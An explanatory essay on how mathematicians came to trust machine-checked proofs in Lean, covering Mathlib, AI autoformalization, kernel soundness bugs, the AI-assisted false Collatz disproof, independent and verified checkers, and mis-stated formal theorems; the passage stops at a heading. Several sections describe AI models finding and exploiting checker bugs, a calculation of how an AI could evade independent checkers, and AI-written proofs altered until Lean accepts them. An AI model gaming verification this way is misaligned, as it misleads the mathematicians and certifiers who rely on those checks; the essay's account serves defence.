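The four-colour theorem was no longer in much doubt when Gonthier formalized it. The Kepler conjecture was harder to referee, as Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of referees, who worked for years before they gave up on checking all the computations and declared themselves "99% certain" of the proof. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with their caveat.

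In 2003, while the review was stalled, Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof. Flyspeck finished in August 2014 with some 500,000 lines of proof scripts, and its report appeared in 2017. Fukui regards it as the first time a machine certified a proof that referees could not.

Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", meaning it can be built from simple commutative pieces. Their proof of this result, the odd-order theorem, is long but uses no computer, and mathematicians didn't doubt it. Gonthier and colleagues completed a formal version in Coq in 2012, which showed that proof assistants could handle a long conceptual argument as well as a large calculation. The theorem also supports the classification of finite simple groups, which is one of the hardest results in mathematics to check because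 its original proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced the classification complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004 and took more than 1,200 pages to close.

### Why most mathematicians stayed away

He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, calls these efforts heroic but says that most working mathematicians regarded them as "somebody else's business". They had reason to, since a mathematician could not spend years formalizing a new result of ordinary length only to confirm what they already believed. When Voevodsky looked for a practical proof assistant around 2000, he found the subject almost forbidden among mathematicians. Conversations drifted to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he considered irrelevant, or to the one or two existing verifications, which people cited only to show how impractical the idea was.

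Voevodsky also found that none of the existing systems suited the abstract mathematics he worked on. He designed new foundations with a proof assistant in mind from the start, and by 2014 he was using one every day. He no longer worried about how to convince others that his arguments were correct. But he admitted that most mathematicians still thought using a proof assistant was a bad idea.

The big projects did not make formalizing much easier for the next person, either. They used different proof assistants, and a lemma proved in one was not directly usable in another. Their libraries covered what a particular theorem needed, so someone in a different field would have had to start by formalizing textbooks.

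### What Lean and Mathlib added

Mathlib began in 2017, when Mario Carneiro, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Johannes Hölzl started a separate collection from parts of Lean's core library. By Hales's count, more than 700 people have contributed to it, and it contains over 100,000 definitions in addition to its theorems. Because contributors all use the same definitions, a result about groups can be used with a result about topological spaces even if their authors have never met.

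This only works if people keep the library consistent. Anyone can propose an addition. Software checks that everything still compiles, and then human reviewers check what the kernel cannot: whether a definition is the right one, whether a theorem is general enough for others to reuse, and whether the proof will be easy to maintain. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, suggests that formalizing a theorem to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the writer has to find the best statement and the most efficient proof.

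Mathlib's contributors also chose material that mathematicians cared about. Kevin Buzzard recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates a year at Imperial College London to formalize the standard curriculum. In 2019 he, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized perfectoid spaces, the objects for which Peter Scholze had won a Fields Medal the year before. Buzzard calls this a marketing strategy, and writes in "Calabi-Yau at 50" that it shifted the Lean community "overnight" from computer scientists and logicians to mainstream mathematicians. That is an enthusiast's account, and the library is still uneven. In January 2026 it had perfectoid spaces but no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use all the time.

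Scholze supplied the next test in December 2020, when he challenged Lean's users to verify a central theorem of condensed mathematics, a new way of combining algebra with topology, because he was not sure his proof was right. The project, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in July 2022. Unlike the decades-old theorems that Gonthier and his colleagues had formalized, this one came from current research, and the proof assistant resolved a leading mathematician's doubt about his own work.

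The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project showed how much faster formalization could be with a good library and a good plan. The conjecture is, roughly, that a set which grows only a little when one adds its members together must be closely related to a subgroup, which doesn't grow at all. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians who proved it, began formalizing the proof with collaborators in November 2023, days after it appeared, and they finished on 5 December. A mathematics paper typically takes more than a year to go from preprint to journal publication, so the formal proof was ready long before refereeing would normally have ended.

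### How strangers can share a proof

Tao's collaborators organized their work with a blueprint, a tool that Massot developed. A blueprint breaks a proof into small statements and shows which ones depend on which others. A volunteer can pick one statement, assume the ones it depends on, and prove it without understanding the rest. Once every statement is proved, Lean checks that the proofs fit together. The Simons Foundation describes how software engineers with a few free hours on weekends proved parts of the prime number theorem, which describes how quickly primes become rarer as numbers get larger. In June 2025, participants in a two-week workshop spent five eight-hour days proving the remaining parts, and Alex Kontorovich completed the last step.

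The Equational Theories Project applied this way of working on a much larger scale. It started in September 2024 with a question about the simplest algebraic laws (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*). These laws describe an operation ⋄ that combines two elements of a set into one. Examples are the commutative law, x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, and the associative law, x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, participants asked whether an operation that satisfies the first must also satisfy the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

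Many answers follow from others, because if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. So only 10,657 of the about 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. Showing that an implication is false requires an operation that obeys the first law but breaks the second. Sometimes a small multiplication table is enough. The hardest case took several months, and several contributors wrote its Lean proof, which was just over 4,000 lines long. The participants had formal answers to all 22 million questions by April 2025.

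Earlier online collaborations, called Polymath projects, relied on human moderators to review each contribution and combine it with the others. Bolan and colleagues say this could not have worked for millions of statements. In their project, contributors submitted results in Lean, so the organizers did not need to know whether a contributor was a professor, an amateur or a program that searches for proofs.

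### The trust bottleneck

This is the best evidence for the Simons Foundation's claim that Lean relieves the trust bottleneck, which is mathematicians' need to rely on results they cannot check themselves. The foundation argues that others can confidently build on a paper that comes with a formal proof, wherever it was published. The foundation and its sister charity have given Lean's developers millions of dollars, so it is not neutral, but its reasoning agrees with what Voevodsky and the journal editors said about reputation.

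The equational project was unusually well suited to strangers, though, because anyone can understand its statements and its organizers wrote them before the contributors began. Readers have to trust a stranger more when both the theorem and the definitions are new, because somebody has to check that the definitions mean what the stranger says they mean.

Fukui's own case shows what a proof assistant can do for an outsider. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had settled the famous problem of whether nine different square numbers can fill a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A number theory journal sent back his 60-page paper without a full review. The reviewer explained that such papers nearly always contain a subtle mistake that few experts would agree to look for, and advised him to formalize the argument in Lean. He spent months doing so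 with AI coding agents. Lean verified much of the argument, but the last step depended on a claim he had never proved. He had shown that certain polynomials are not perfect squares, but he needed to show that their values are never square numbers. For instance, t² + 1 is not a perfect square as a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

Lean made Fukui write the missing claim down as a hypothesis, which let him see that he had no proof of it, whereas a referee might have pointed to the mistake directly. No expert had to spend weeks establishing this. But Fukui notes that people still decide whose files they will run, read and build on. When a mathematician released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, dozens of people rebuilt it within a day, but Fukui doubts we can infer from this how they would have treated an unknown author.

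### How far adoption has spread

Taylor, an analyst with little programming experience, is closer to an ordinary user than most people who write about Lean. Taylor took a short course in autumn 2025, with about ten hours of classes, and claims to have been probably the worst student. In February 2026 a co-author suggested using AI to write the Lean code, and within a month they had formalized two of their joint papers. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same with their own papers. Taylor uses Lean while work on a paper is in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations tends to divide into five or six nearly independent parts, which must all fit together at the end. Once one part has been formally checked, the authors can rely on it and take more risks with the others.

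It is hard to tell how typical this is. Collins, Frieder and colleagues surveyed 31 people in late 2025 for *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), recruiting mostly through mailing lists and social media. Most who answered the question wanted AI to help with formalizing but wanted to keep at least some control. In an experiment with seven participants, access to AI tools raised the chance of a correct formalization by about 30 percentage points, with no clear effect on the time it took. Samples this small, drawn from people already interested in the subject, are weak evidence about mathematicians at large. Mathlib's 700 contributors are also a tiny part of the profession.

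Journals have been slower than individual mathematicians to accept proof assistants. Kontorovich edited a special issue of *Experimental Mathematics* on them in 2023, and Fukui's reviewer recommended Lean. But Greiffenhagen found that computer verification had not become standard practice for published proofs. Some of the editors he interviewed refuse papers that depend on results no journal has accepted. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude a paper that builds on a stranger's machine-checked lemma until a journal accepted the lemma. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of several famous problems, still requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize. A mathematician may therefore be justified in building on a stranger's formal proof even though journals and prize-givers rely on other evidence.

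### The fall in cost

The biggest change in 2026 was that formalizing a proof took much less human work. Hales dates the arrival of autoformalization as a practical tool to that year. In autoformalization, an AI system reads an ordinary proof and writes the formal one. The company Math Inc. had formalized the prime number theorem with AI in September 2025, but people had to step in whenever the system got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported producing 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering much of a standard textbook, in two weeks. In March Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, and in May researchers at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks.

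Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard had begun a funded five-year project in 2024 to formalize a proof, which at first took for granted much of the mathematics known by the 1980s. Anthropic's Claude overtook that project, producing 13 million lines in 11 days. Flyspeck had needed about 20 work-years to produce 500,000. Buzzard is reportedly "still not depressed", because Claude took a somewhat different route through the literature from his team's, which leaves them work to do.

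The comparison exaggerates the change in some ways. The eleven days count only calendar time, not the computing power used or the years people had spent building Lean and Mathlib. Lines of code are also a poor measure of achievement. The 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 when people pruned it, and the Fermat proof is more than five times as long as all of Mathlib, which reviewers have kept compact for reuse. Still, these adjustments don't come close to closing the gap between decades of labour and eleven days. The objection that formalizing takes too much work, which had been decisive for most mathematicians since the 1970s, is now much weaker for anyone with access to the best AI models.

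### The case against formalizing everything

A sceptic can accept that Lean checks proofs correctly and still doubt that most mathematics needs it. Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought serious errors were rare. They expected the community to find mistakes in important papers, because people use those papers, and some of their colleagues argued that mistakes in papers nobody reads do no harm. Theorems also often turn out to be true even when their proofs contain errors. Voevodsky's weaker lemma was enough for every application of the false one. One interviewee found a fatal mistake in a proof and withdrew the paper just before publication, but someone else proved the same result two years later. On this view, mathematicians' sense of what is true is more reliable than their written arguments, so correcting the arguments would prevent little harm.

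Expert judgement also helps referees decide what to check closely. The number theorist Andrew Granville explains in *Accepted proofs* (2023) that a referee who has seen a type of argument before may skip the familiar details and concentrate on those that experience suggests could cause trouble. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step equally thoroughly, including thousands that no specialist would question.

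Granville also observes that people in combinatorics learn proofs and adapt them to new problems. General theorems are often of little use there, because they tend to cover only the known cases and some uninteresting extensions. A combinatorialist therefore needs to understand how a proof works, and can't just build on a checked result without reading it. People who formalized proofs by hand gained some of that understanding. Taylor praises human-led formalization for this reason, but uses autoformalization mainly to check quickly that a theorem is correct. So as formalizing becomes automated, it loses one of the benefits that its advocates used to claim for it. It also doesn't help mathematicians decide which theorems are worth having. Kontorovich notes that Lean will certify even a trivial statement, such as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

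This is a good case against requiring a formal proof of every short paper by an experienced author in a busy field. It is a weaker defence of the old system in general. It depends on users finding the errors that referees miss, but several groups used Voevodsky's paper for at least six years without noticing that a key lemma was false. It also does not help with a proof like Hales's, which a panel of willing experts could not fully verify, or with an author like Fukui, whose work no expert was willing to read.

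It also assumes that there are enough experts. Greiffenhagen's editors were already complaining of too many papers and too few referees before OpenAI released 722 papers in one day. Referees save time by trusting authors with a good record and arguments that look familiar. An AI system can write a long technical argument that looks like many correct ones but that no author has checked. A referee who took the usual shortcuts with such a paper would skip the parts that most need checking.

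## Errors in the checking software and how independent checkers guard against them

A proof assistant's kernel doesn't skip steps as a referee might, but like any program it can have bugs. Many of these bugs, such as those that make the kernel crash or reject a correct proof, don't lead anyone to believe something false. A soundness bug is more serious because it lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

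If a checker accepts a single proof of a false statement, it can be made to accept any statement. Suppose it has accepted 0 = 1, and let P be the claim that there are only ten prime numbers. An "or" statement is true if either half is, so "0 = 1 or P" follows from 0 = 1. But arithmetic also proves that 0 is not 1, which leaves only P. Every step after the bad one obeys the rules, and the same steps work for any other P. A soundness bug does not affect proofs that make no use of the faulty code, and people can confirm this by rerunning those proofs on the repaired kernel.

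### How often kernels have failed

Sozeau, Forster and colleagues report in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. They attribute these bugs to the checker's code rather than to Coq's logic, which they consider very reliable. An efficient checker is complicated, and much of its code depends on unstated assumptions that a later change can break.

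Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel to make it faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro thinks testing is a weak defence against such bugs, because they tend to occur in cases the developer never considered.

In 2026 AI models became good at finding errors in proof-checking software. In an experiment that March, an AI model searched the kernels of several proof assistants. It produced seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and two in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. It found none in Lean's official kernel, which was some evidence in that kernel's favour but showed only what one model could find at the time.

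Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release note in the Lean Language Reference, explains that an attacker could use the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways, so this bug added little danger, but the next one was more serious.

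### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for decades, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs.

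The bug in Lean's kernel concerned data types defined in terms of themselves through another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel first converts such a definition into a simpler form. In some cases this conversion dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it, so that part could contain nonsense. nanoda did check that part, but it failed to check one label in a different kind of expression. The false proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel did not check.

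Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both discoveries came when they did because models had become strong enough to make them.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and they published the repaired version the same day. The release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that a proof exploiting the bug could pass even Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

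With help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, the developers then searched the kernel using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the release note of 10 August, lists five soundness problems, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could also get past the recommended procedure if it used only Lean's own kernel. The developers added tests for the Collatz exploit to their public collection of checkers. They also made nanoda a default part of their online checking service and began tracking its updates daily so that the service would not run an outdated version.

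Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming, Lean's facility for writing programs that construct proofs, because the exploit depended on it. De Moura rejected the proposal. Lean's design treats everything outside the kernel as untrusted, and someone could submit a bad proof by writing the compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself.

### The arithmetic of independence

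Suppose that each of two checkers passes a bad proof by accident once in 1,000 times. (The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.) If their failures are independent, the chance that both pass the same bad proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance that checker B passes a bad proof that A has already passed. If the checkers are independent, this chance is still one in 1,000, but it can be much higher if they have a common origin. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because he had adapted that part of the code from the kernel. For a proof that exploits this bug, P(B | A) is 1, so running lean4lean as well adds no protection. Checkers that different people write in different languages are less likely to share a mistake, although two careful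 programmers can still overlook the same difficult case.

Even two completely independent checkers give little protection against an AI that searches for a bad proof both will accept. If each random bad proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, the chance that at least one of N passes is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ. This is about 63 per cent for a million attempts and 95 per cent for three million, and a computer can make that many.

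An AI that searches cleverly would need far fewer attempts, because it can attack each checker separately. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it would need about 1,000 attempts on average to find a weakness in A and another 1,000 to find one in B, for a total of 2,000 instead of a million. It must then combine the two weaknesses so that the same invalid step gets past both checkers, as in the Collatz proof. This may be difficult or sometimes impossible, so a further checker still makes cheating harder. But we cannot calculate how much harder from the rate at which the checkers fail by accident.

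De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people use current versions, since the false disproof needed two distinct bugs. Anyone who had updated nanoda that week would have seen it reject the proof. But updating helps only with bugs that somebody has reported.

Breitner has never seen an AI system try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had done so unprompted. The Lean Language Reference still advises caution. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to deceive the checker, and it puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group.

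### Checking a proof without running its author's code

Compiling a Lean project runs programs its author wrote, because tactics are programs. These programs can do anything the user's computer allows, including altering the checker's memory or deleting files. Buzzard therefore put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, before he tried to compile it.

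The recommended procedure uses a tool called comparator. The person who wants a proof first writes a file that contains only the formal statement. Comparator compiles the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports the finished proof term to a data file, which it then checks outside the sandbox. The data file contains no instructions to execute, so the author's code cannot interfere with the checkers. Comparator also confirms that the submitted theorem and all the definitions it uses match the original statement, and that the proof uses no unapproved axioms.

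Exporting the proof before checking it would have stopped Hulin's bug, which needed a program running beside the kernel. It did not stop the Collatz bug, because the invalid step was in the proof itself and remained in the exported file. Lean's manual therefore recommends running several kernels on that file.

In September the security company Trail of Bits found a problem outside the kernel that shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem by exploiting a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean's editor displayed its usual marks for a checked proof. But the proof relied on the compiler to evaluate the function, and Lean records such reliance as an additional axiom, so anyone who looked at the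 list would have noticed. Lean's developers merged the main fix about three hours after the report and repaired the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the checker has no soundness bugs. Carneiro has been doing this for lean4lean, and the attempt exposed a bug before the proof was finished. The kernel used a fixed-size field to record which variables occurred in each expression. An extremely deep expression could overflow the field, and the program then reported an error but carried on as if the expression contained no variables. Carneiro found the bug when he failed to prove the code correct and traced the reason. When the Collatz bug appeared, his proof did not yet cover the part of the checker that contained it. De Moura thinks that completing the proof would have revealed that bug.

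Breitner wanted something sooner, so in late July he asked Anthropic's Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. He then turned to a checker that needs only one proof, which covers everything it could accept. Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, and its correctness proof under his supervision, and Lean's developers included con-leche in their October release.

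According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the theorem about con-leche states that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of them can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A falsehood such as 0 = 1 has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This guarantee covers every programming mistake in the checker's algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so an AI searching the algorithm for a way to get a falsehood accepted would not find one.

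The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, and because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, nobody can remove an assumption of this kind by proving Lean's soundness within Lean. Lean's official kernel also checked the correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Other checkers can examine the same proof, so trust in it need not depend on that kernel alone. People must still read the correctness theorem to see that it establishes what they want, especially because an AI wrote the proof.

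The largest practical gap is between con-leche's source code and the running program, which depends on Lean's compiler and on supporting software such as the library that handles very large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved with a tool called Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Using the same algorithm in two checkers would normally be a weakness, because they would share its mistakes, but here the proof covers the algorithm. The remaining errors are most likely to be in the compilers, and the two programs use different ones. A false proof would get past both checkers only if an error affected them in the same way.

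People soon relied on these checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites both checkers among the reasons for confidence in that proof.

### The cost of running a proof again

Re-checking protects people only if someone has the computing resources to do it. Buzzard needed a borrowed machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the Fermat proof, so most mathematicians couldn't do that themselves. Compiling is the demanding part because the tactics have to construct the proof again. But once one person has exported the proof, others can check the exported file without compiling anything. They don't have to trust the person who made the file, since it contains the whole proof.

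*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) supplies such a file, a 7.7-gigabyte download that expands to 61.6 gigabytes. Running comparator on it takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. The table compares Sutherland's timings with Carneiro's and de Moura's timings for Mathlib. The comparison is only rough because the machines differ and Mathlib grew between the measurements.

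| Proof | Checker | Processor threads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib and the libraries it needs | Lean's official kernel | 1 | 45 minutes |
| Mathlib and the libraries it needs | lean4lean | 1 | 59 minutes |
| Mathlib | con-leche | 8 | about 100 seconds |
| Riemann Hypothesis | nanoda | 80 | 28 minutes |
| Riemann Hypothesis | con-leche | 64 | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

The verified checker is also the fastest here, so people don't have to give up speed for safety. They may still have trouble finding a checker that can handle a given proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the Riemann proof because they did not support one of its definitions, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Declining is a safe way to fail, but it leaves the proof with fewer independent checks.

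Proofs are also outgrowing these tools. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers does not scale that far. His team is working on a more compact file format and on checking only what has changed. Until these changes work, fewer people will be able to re-check the largest proofs themselves.

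### Distrust or reassurance

In Xena, Buzzard describes two extreme reactions to theorems that come with Lean code. Some people say that such a theorem must be correct because that is how Lean works. Others say that Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, and that AI systems cheat, so Lean's acceptance of a proof is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

Paulson makes a more careful case for distrust. He wrote two days after the Collatz fix and did not gloat, since his own system, Isabelle, has had soundness bugs too. He objects that Lean's kernel does work that other systems do outside theirs. Isabelle builds recursive data types from a few basic principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in that construction cannot produce a false theorem. Lean's history supports his objection, because Lean 3 handled nested definitions outside the kernel, and the developers moved them inside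 for speed in Lean 4, where the Collatz bug appeared. Paulson thinks people who care most about soundness should use HOL Light or HOL4, or best of all Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Lean's developers are now simplifying their kernel's logic, which suggests that they accept part of the criticism.

Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for such checkers to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. The bug hunt that followed the Collatz report weakens this argument, because nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam's search found in Lean's kernel. Those were deliberate tests rather than false proofs presented as real, but they show that an independent checker can often catch what a kernel misses. Stored proofs also let people check an AI's work without running its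 code, which matters more now than it did in the 1970s, when Milner's design saved memory by not storing proofs.

The repairs were quick and public. Outsiders found the July bugs because anyone can read the kernel's code, and the developers published an account of what had gone wrong. An ordinary user was unlikely to have run into the Collatz bug by accident, because Lean's normal input system catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. These bugs give little reason to doubt theorems that people formalized in good faith.

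But the Collatz case was an easy test of public scrutiny. Kumar published the proof openly, and it claimed to settle a famous problem in the direction nobody expected, so people were bound to look for a mistake. A false proof of a dull and plausible statement, such as a safety property of some company's software, might attract no attention. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) points out that anyone who had used Lean to produce evidence for a safety or security certificate could not rely on those proofs until they had re-checked them with a repaired kernel. It also quotes de Moura's prediction: "This is going to keep happening."

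So the distrustful reading was right that, in July 2026, Lean's kernel alone was not enough to check proofs by authors who might cheat. Since October, people have had a better option. They can export the proof and check it with con-leche, con-ron and checkers that other people wrote. A false proof would then have to get past two compilers and several unrelated programs.

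## Whether the formal statement says what people think it says

A proof that passes several independent checkers almost certainly establishes its formal statement, but the formal statement may not be the theorem people have in mind. On 12 November 2026, eight days before the release of the Riemann proof, Buzzard published four questions on Xena for anyone who hears that a theorem "was checked in Lean", especially if an AI wrote the code:

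1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Anyone with a large enough computer can check whether the code compiles. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Buzzard recommends comparator and its stricter "paranoid" mode for checking that the code proves the stated theorem without exploiting a kernel bug. But comparator needs a trusted copy of the formal statement to compare the theorem with, and somebody still has to read that copy and judge whether it expresses what people intend.

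### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks right. With some variables renamed, it reads:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, if x, y, z and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, then

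0³ + 0³ = 0 = 0³,

so the formal statement is false. Requiring x and y to be positive would repair it.

Anyone who tried to prove this version would discover the mistake, because a false statement has no proof. But an AI system told to prove or disprove it could disprove it in a line or two, producing a valid Lean disproof of a statement named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

A mistake that leaves the statement true is harder to notice. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library that defines `IsPrime` to mean "prime and greater than 3". Users could then prove that every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. This is false for 2 and 3, but the kernel would accept the proof, and others might build on the theorem without checking the definition.

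A theorem can also be true because its hypotheses contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes this happening in a Lean version of a reference-book formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, which are functions used in optics. A translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary language had been judged faithful. A review of the proof then showed that two hypotheses, one about the completeness of a list of zeros and one about its order, could not both be true. The project now tests for this automatically by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and running the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

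### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because, as Guu notes, it involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in October 2026. The file with the formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of those lines. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom could not rely on definitions that experts had reviewed. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of these groups.

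Buzzard thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a slip in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had produced a different group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. But if one entry were accidentally so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the statement would be true but worthless. So the proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, but not that every entry is as narrow as it should be.

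An open problem has no proof, so it lacks even this evidence. In November 2026 someone proposed adding a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, to Formal Conjectures. This is Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean. The statement relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which did not yet have all the required definitions.

Guu's own project combined such libraries. Its theorem, part of a subject called moonshine, identifies the Monster as the symmetry group of a certain algebraic object. The Lean statement is three lines long, but the definition of the Monster comes from Axiom's code and the definition of the algebraic object from another repository. The repositories used different versions of Lean and Mathlib and represented one of the central objects differently, so Guu's team had to update one repository and prove that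 the two representations matched. Any later update to either repository could change a definition, and a successful build would not show whether the theorem still had its intended meaning.

Guu calls reusing definitions that nobody has checked "semantic debt" and concludes that most people will have to trust each library's maintainers. That seems right for work on this scale. Rerunning a proof takes computing time, but judging 5,600 lines of group theory requires an expert, and other people cannot easily tell how carefully the expert read them.

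### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by one of its unreleased models. The company had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to release them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Around 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent.

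Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which algebraists had been trying to settle since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and it seems to Buzzard that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. Readers may still assume that every main theorem was covered. The Lean file for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of statements prepared for comparator, which can confirm that the proof establishes the corollary but cannot check whether the corollary is the theorem in the paper's title.

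OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors, because more than half of the papers had no Lean code and all three withdrawals came from the same kind of mistake. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

Even if a Lean statement matches a paper's main theorem, the Lean proof may not follow the paper's argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines an earlier OpenAI proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so a reader cannot infer from the Lean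 proof that the written one is correct. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if the formal statement is faithful, because any valid proof of that statement is enough. The mismatch matters to people who want to learn the method or use an intermediate step.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This result applies to procedures that must work for every possible text, so it does not prevent a mathematician from confirming that one particular Lean statement is correct.

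### Shortcuts in AI-written proofs

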